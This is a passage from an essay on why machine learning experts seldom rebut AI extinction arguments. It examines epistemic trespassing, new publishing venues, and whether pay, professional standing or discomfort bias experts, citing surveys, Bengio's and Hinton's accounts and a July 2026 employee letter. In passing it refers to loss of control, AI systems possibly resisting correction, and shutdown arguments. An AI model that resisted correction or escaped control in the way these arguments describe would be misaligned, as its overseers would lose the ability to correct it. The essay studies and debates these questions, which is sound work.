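By October 2022 Hobbhahn had discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. He talked to them individually, gave talks, and stood beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction - questions welcome" at two large gatherings of students. Most people were more open than he had expected. They usually thought that deliberate misuse was a much bigger problem than unintended side effects, and many thought intuitively that AI is a tool that will do what we want. After some discussion, they generally agreed that the side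 effects were less far-fetched than they had sounded.

He did worst when he started with extinction, because people then assumed that he wanted attention or didn't do serious research. He could see why, since he is sceptical himself when people say that nuclear power plants will end civilisation, because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen. When he started with a technical problem, extinction often still came up, but only after half an hour or so.

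The handful of professors and postdocs he met were the most dismissive, though with many exceptions. He attributes this partly to their having seen several waves of AI hype come to nothing. If so, their doubts came partly from experience, and defining unfamiliar terms wouldn't remove them.

Hobbhahn also learned from the academics that universities had already produced much relevant work on robustness and on interpreting models, and that safety researchers sometimes reinvented it. Language researchers have likewise complained that newcomers who study the inner workings of models reinvent existing work. So the proponents are also outsiders to a literature that the machine learning expert already knows.

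His evidence has limits. He was an advocate reporting on his own conversations, mostly with students in one country, and some people may have agreed only out of politeness. He says himself that people rarely changed what they did, even when they agreed that the problem was serious.

### "It's outside my field"

An expert could learn all the vocabulary and still feel that she has no business judging the argument. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the title phrase for judging matters outside one's field of expertise, and he thinks that recognising how common this is should make us more modest. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who championed the health benefits of vitamin C when medical experts denied them. Ballantyne, quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing”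 and Intellectual Modesty*, says that researchers ran studies and found that high doses did not have the effects Pauling claimed, and that Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

A researcher who is modest about subjects outside her field has a good reason to stay silent or say "I don't know enough to judge", but not to dismiss the argument confidently. Saying "this is nonsense" oversteps her expertise as much as a 20-page rebuttal would, and probably more, because a rebuttal can stick to the one premise she understands, such as whether training gives models stable goals, while a dismissal covers the whole argument, including the parts about decision theory and economic growth.

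The rule against trespassing also applies to proponents of the extinction argument. Hinton and Bengio are trespassing when they predict how governments will respond to dangerous AI, and Bostrom may be when he writes about machine learning. Nobody is an expert in every field the argument draws on, so a strict ban on trespassing would leave nobody to discuss it.

It is also unclear who counts as an expert on AI extinction risk. Medical researchers could test vitamin C on patients, and Pauling was wrong to dismiss their results. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so people who study AI risk full-time have no record of correct predictions, though they have read more about it than others. In the blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noahpinion objects to Ballantyne by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If only people who have spent years on the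 forums count as experts on extinction, the experts will mostly be people who found the arguments convincing enough to stay.

Neil Levy, whose work on platforms came up earlier, offers a more practical rule with Varley in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can justifiably form their own opinions more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also have a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. By deference, Levy and Varley mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. For our researcher, this would mean finding out what alignment researchers already dispute among themselves before she announces a flaw.

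Some objections need hardly any specialist knowledge. Ballantyne notes that Socrates didn't need to know the trades of Athens's experts to expose contradictions in what they said. A careful outsider can likewise notice when a word changes meaning between two premises, as Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" does.

### Is entry getting easier?

Much of the evidence above dates from 2022, when an outsider had little to read except books and forum posts. Outsiders can now read academic papers too. Swoboda and colleagues' journal article sets out the main argument in steps, and Thorstad's papers show what an answer looks like. In the discussion under *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, one of the study's authors singled out *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, by Richard Ngo and two colleagues, because it was written for a machine learning audience.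 The machine learning conference ICLR later accepted it.

Critics can also get into journals without a long wait. Bareis and colleagues submitted their review of the assumptions behind existential risk on 20 August 2025, and the journal accepted it 97 days later, on 25 November. They argue for shifting attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how people build AI into society.

Machine learning conferences have also become more open to position papers, which defend a view and needn't report new experiments. ICML introduced a separate track for them in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. A researcher can now submit a rebuttal to a conference that her colleagues respect, though she still has to persuade the reviewers to accept it.

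The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, is the closest thing to a common starting text. It surveys the scientific evidence on many risks from AI, including loss of control, in language meant for policymakers. A newcomer can use it to learn what researchers have observed. But it doesn't defend a numbered argument for extinction, so a critic would still have to look elsewhere for premises to dispute.

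Safety researchers are also planning a journal of their own, *An alignment journal*. Its founders have recruited advisers including Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. They admit that donors will influence how it develops. The journal could provide the review that ideas posted on forums have lacked. Whether outsiders read it will probably depend on whether the editors ask them to review submissions.

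I expect the vocabulary is now the smallest obstacle. Someone who only needs a term explained can paste the sentence into a chatbot or ask a colleague, since Saphra describes safety as a very hot topic in university departments.

A critic can dispute instrumental convergence without access to a model, but testing the argument's empirical steps has become harder for academics. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. An outside researcher who wants to test whether the latest systems resist correction depends on companies for access, and training a comparable system would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

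## How much do money, careers and discomfort explain?

The companies that control access to the most advanced models also employ many of the people who understand those models best. When an expert dismisses the extinction arguments, people may therefore ask who pays her instead of considering her reasons. Those who explain doubt this way often treat three incentives as one: pay and shares from AI companies, standing among colleagues, and the discomfort of thinking that one's own work is dangerous. These incentives should have different observable effects.

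| Incentive | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares | people at AI companies rate the danger lower than similar people at universities | no gap between employers, or staff who warn at their own expense |
| Standing | people say less under their own names than anonymously, and speak up once respected colleagues do | the same opinions in public and in private |
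| Discomfort | people whose work is closest to the supposed danger avoid the subject most | those same people studying it closely and deciding that it is real |

Pay is a poor explanation for the shortage of rebuttals. A company that wanted to keep investors and lawmakers calm would welcome a premise-by-premise rebuttal of the extinction argument from a respected employee, and might well give her time to write it. Pay could explain why someone doubts the argument, or why she keeps quiet about finding it plausible, but it doesn't explain why a doubter doesn't write down her objections.

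Professional standing is a better explanation than money. If colleagues think the subject is silly, a researcher can look odd for spending a month on it, even to refute it. But most of the evidence of this pressure comes from people who are worried about extinction. The Center for AI Safety said in 2023 that such concerns were hard to voice, and some of the academics Hobbhahn met assumed that anyone who opened with extinction didn't do serious research. Discomfort would mainly lead people to avoid reading the arguments or to accept the first reassuring answer.

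### Do people at companies worry less?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent in industry and the median respondent in academia both put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5%.

The survey also asked how good or bad it would be overall if machines outperformed people at every task. Respondents in industry gave slightly higher probabilities to the good outcomes, with medians of 30% against 25% for "on balance good" and 12.75% against 10% for "extremely good". The medians for the bad outcomes were identical. If pay had any effect on these answers, it made people more hopeful about the benefits without making them less worried about the harms. In Field's much smaller survey, however, industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate the risks.

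The matching 5% figures are weaker evidence than they look. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, which can hide a modest gap. "Industry" presumably also includes researchers at firms with no stake in building the most powerful models. Someone alarmed by the danger might also refuse to work for an AI company, or might join one to make its models safer, and either choice would distort the comparison. Following the same people as they changed employers would be more informative.

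Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. We'd expect this gap if discomfort stops people from thinking about the question and so keeps them calm. But people who are already worried also have more reason to think about it, so we can't conclude from these figures that avoidance explains the gap.

### Bengio looks back

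Yoshua Bengio has described the discomfort first-hand. In May 2023, a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denies saying this and explains that he meant it is emotionally hard for people who have built a career on bringing something good to the world to ask whether their work is dangerous.

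He had encountered the argument years earlier, in a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood it intellectually but kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". Accepting it would have meant questioning the value of his work. He thinks human nature leads people to dismiss such thoughts or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

In the same essay, though, Bengio gives ordinary reasons for his earlier view. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also thought it was difficult to design safety mechanisms for unknown kinds of machines, which is close to Littman's point about airbags. Someone with no career at stake could have believed all of this in 2019.

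Bengio changed his mind when the evidence changed, despite the discomfort. When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two it had impressed him anyway, and GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning. He came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He still had just as much of his life invested in AI, so changing his mind was no easier than it would have been in 2019. Discomfort may have delayed him by making it easier to rely on the reasons he already had.

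Even this reading needs some caution, because people who change their minds explain their past views in light of their present ones. Bengio now finds the argument strong, so he thinks his failure to act on it in 2019 needs a psychological explanation. If progress had stalled after ChatGPT, he might remember having sensibly ignored a scare in those years. A researcher who once found the argument strong and no longer does could say, just as sincerely, that she got carried away by her friends' alarm.

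Still, Bengio's description of himself as "looking the other way" is unflattering, which gives it some credibility. He also writes that biases are most likely still affecting his thinking, and he encourages people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton's testimony is mostly about pay. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million (Fortune, 2023). When he resigned in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes him as adding, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

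Hinton denied that he had left Google in order to criticise it and said the company had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He also had reasons for leaving that were unconnected with AI risk. In the extracts in *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review*, he complains that he was getting too old for technical work that involves remembering lots of details.

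On this account, Hinton's salary affected what he said more than what he believed. MIT Sloan reports that he had long thought computer models weren't as powerful as the human brain. That belief bears on whether the extinction arguments are right, and he abandoned it while he was still drawing the salary. So a company's money can keep a worried employee quiet without making her less worried, and silence from its staff is poor evidence that they think the arguments are wrong.

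Hinton also told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This excuse has more to do with discomfort than with pay. If it is true, it reduces his blame but not the danger from AI. A researcher could use it for years without deciding whether that danger was real.

Yann LeCun ridiculed the idea of extinction in 2023, when he worked for Meta, and said he had "zero concerns" about it in October 2026, after he had left. If Meta's money had been the reason for his opinion, we might have expected it to change after he left. But he still works in AI, so this is only weak evidence that money doesn't explain his view.

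### Incentives to warn

People who warn about extinction have incentives too, including attention, grants and jobs. Very few papers on speech recognition get as much attention as Jacob Coxon's resignation post. A researcher at a safety organisation who concluded that the danger was imaginary might need to find other work and would probably disappoint her friends.

Feelings could also bias people towards accepting the extinction arguments, since it may be pleasant to believe that one is helping to save the world. But Bengio and Hinton don't describe the experience as pleasant. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He told Time that it was like learning that you'd been building a bomb. According to Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months. Both men were already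 famous, so they needed the attention less than most people.

The most common charge is that talk of extinction serves AI companies' interests. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, Emily Bender says that the May 2023 statement looked like a media stunt that painted the signers' technology as "way more powerful and effective than it is". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told the same reporter that such talk diverts attention towards what suits the companies' business model. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly says of AI companies that the term AGI became "central to their marketing efforts".

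Some executives probably do benefit from sounding as though they are building something momentous. But this charge is hard to combine with the claim that pay makes a company's scientists dismiss the danger. If pay can also make them exaggerate it, then pay is consistent with whatever they say and can't be used to predict it. Anyone who uses both explanations has to say in advance when each applies. For instance, she might predict that company staff will talk freely about powerful future machines but say little about faults in the products they sell now. The charge also doesn't apply to Hinton after he left Google, or to Bengio, who is a professor in Montreal.

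Critics have their own audiences, and people who tune in to hear Bender and Hanna mock AI hype may not enjoy an episode in which the two hosts concede a point. A critic who has spent years telling readers that language models are weak would find it embarrassing to announce that they had become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and would find it at least as embarrassing to announce that humanity will probably be fine.

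### The July 2026 letter

Many employees of AI companies have warned publicly about the danger of AI, which we wouldn't expect if their pay made them play it down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

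By the next day the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Joe Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument Thorstad set out to rebut, and Coxon both signed as Anthropic employees. Few people can have more to lose from a slowdown than the leaders of these companies, so the list is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on pay.

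The letter doesn't refute the story, partly because signing it was less risky for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI than it might seem. Both companies endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The blogger thezvi does not name Google or Meta among the endorsers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so their staff are a somewhat better test. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows 191 signers from Google and 62 from Meta. Criticizing an employer publicly is awkward, but one of the Google signers, Swante Scholz, left a signed comment worrying that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophic or existential risks "much more likely".

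Only a small share of staff signed. thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The last percentage is probably too high, because Trask seems to have divided the number of signers from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. Signing was most common at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. We'd expect this if people speak up when it is safe for their careers, but also if Anthropic attracts people who are already worried. The employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been nervous, or not seen the letter, which was one day old.

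In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, are anonymous. Some may have feared for their jobs or standing even though their employers approved. Others may only have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers.

The letter also commits its signers to very little. It doesn't mention extinction or request a slowdown now. Nate Soares complained that it was "softpedaling", and thezvi thinks it was deliberately vague so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while saying that the current pace of development isn't yet dangerous. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed but wanted the United States to keep its lead. Signing doesn't show that either of them accepts the extinction argument.

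People can ask for a general slowdown without giving up much money, and a shareholder could sign a call for one for selfish reasons. Axios compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they slowed down together. A company that slows alone loses customers to its rivals. If every company has to slow at once, it may keep its place, and the rules might even protect a leading company from newcomers.

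Warnings that could hurt the speaker's own company are more telling. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. That includes OpenAI, which had also paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face attack, an expensive step if it only wanted to sound powerful. Pay evidently doesn't stop people at AI companies from believing in the danger or saying so. It may still influence how they say it, since a warning about the whole industry is easier to sign than one about your own employer.

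### Does a motive refute a reason?

Suppose a plumber who sells boilers tells you that yours needs replacing. If he shows you a crack in the heat exchanger, his commission doesn't matter, because you can see the crack. Dismissing his claim because he profits from it would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its source instead of by the reasons for it. But if he just taps the casing and says that in his experience the boiler won't last the winter, you are relying on his judgement, so his commission does matter.

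Both sides of the AI debate make the mistake of explaining their opponents' views by their motives. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, signed the July letter because he agreed with it. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he objects to people who assign ulterior motives to everyone who favours regulation, such as wanting to hype their products or get rules that favour their own company. He knows some of the signers and believes they are sincere. He then suggests that the critics are partly driven by fear, since it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious.

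O'Callahan may be right about the fear, but a frightened critic could still be correct that the rules would favour big companies. The signers' sincerity doesn't settle that question either, because sincere people can support a bad policy. O'Callahan does better with the objection that China would never cooperate, because readers can assess his reply without knowing his motives. He says that safety is in China's interest too, and that a deal would need ways for each side to check on the other.

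When we have to rely on someone's judgement, their motives affect how much we should trust it. Suppose you think the danger from AI is equally likely to be small or large, and you ask two scientists about it. One works for an AI company that would prefer her to sound calm, and the other is independent. The percentages in the first two rows below are invented, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

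| | Company scientist | Independent scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she reassures you if the danger is small | 99% | 90% |
| Chance that she reassures you if the danger is large | 80% | 20% |
| How sure you should be that it is small, if she reassures you | 55% | 82% |
| How sure you should be that it is large, if she warns you | 95% | 89% |

The company scientist's reassurance is very weak evidence that the danger is small, because she would probably have given it either way, but it isn't evidence that the danger is large. A warning from her is slightly stronger evidence than one from the independent scientist, because it goes against her interests.

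That depends on the warning really being against her interests. Suppose her employer likes the publicity, so that she would warn you 15% of the time when the danger is small and 20% when it is large. After hearing her warning, you should be only 57% sure that the danger is large. Much of the argument over the July letter is about which case it resembles, and the endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI make it somewhat more like the second.

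LeCun ("zero concerns"), Melanie Mitchell ("very unlikely") and Hinton, who says he is frightened, all ask us to trust their judgement, so it is fair to ask about their incentives. There is no point in asking about Thorstad's incentives when he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, because anyone who follows the mathematics can check whether the theorem still applies. Motives matter a little even for a written argument, since an author may leave out evidence that hurts her case, but a critic can point to what is missing.

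An expert who suspects that people discount her opinion because of her employer can publish her reasons, so that readers don't have to take her word for it. A researcher at an AI company who thinks the extinction arguments are wrong gains more from doing this than an independent researcher with the same view, because her opinion alone is much less convincing.
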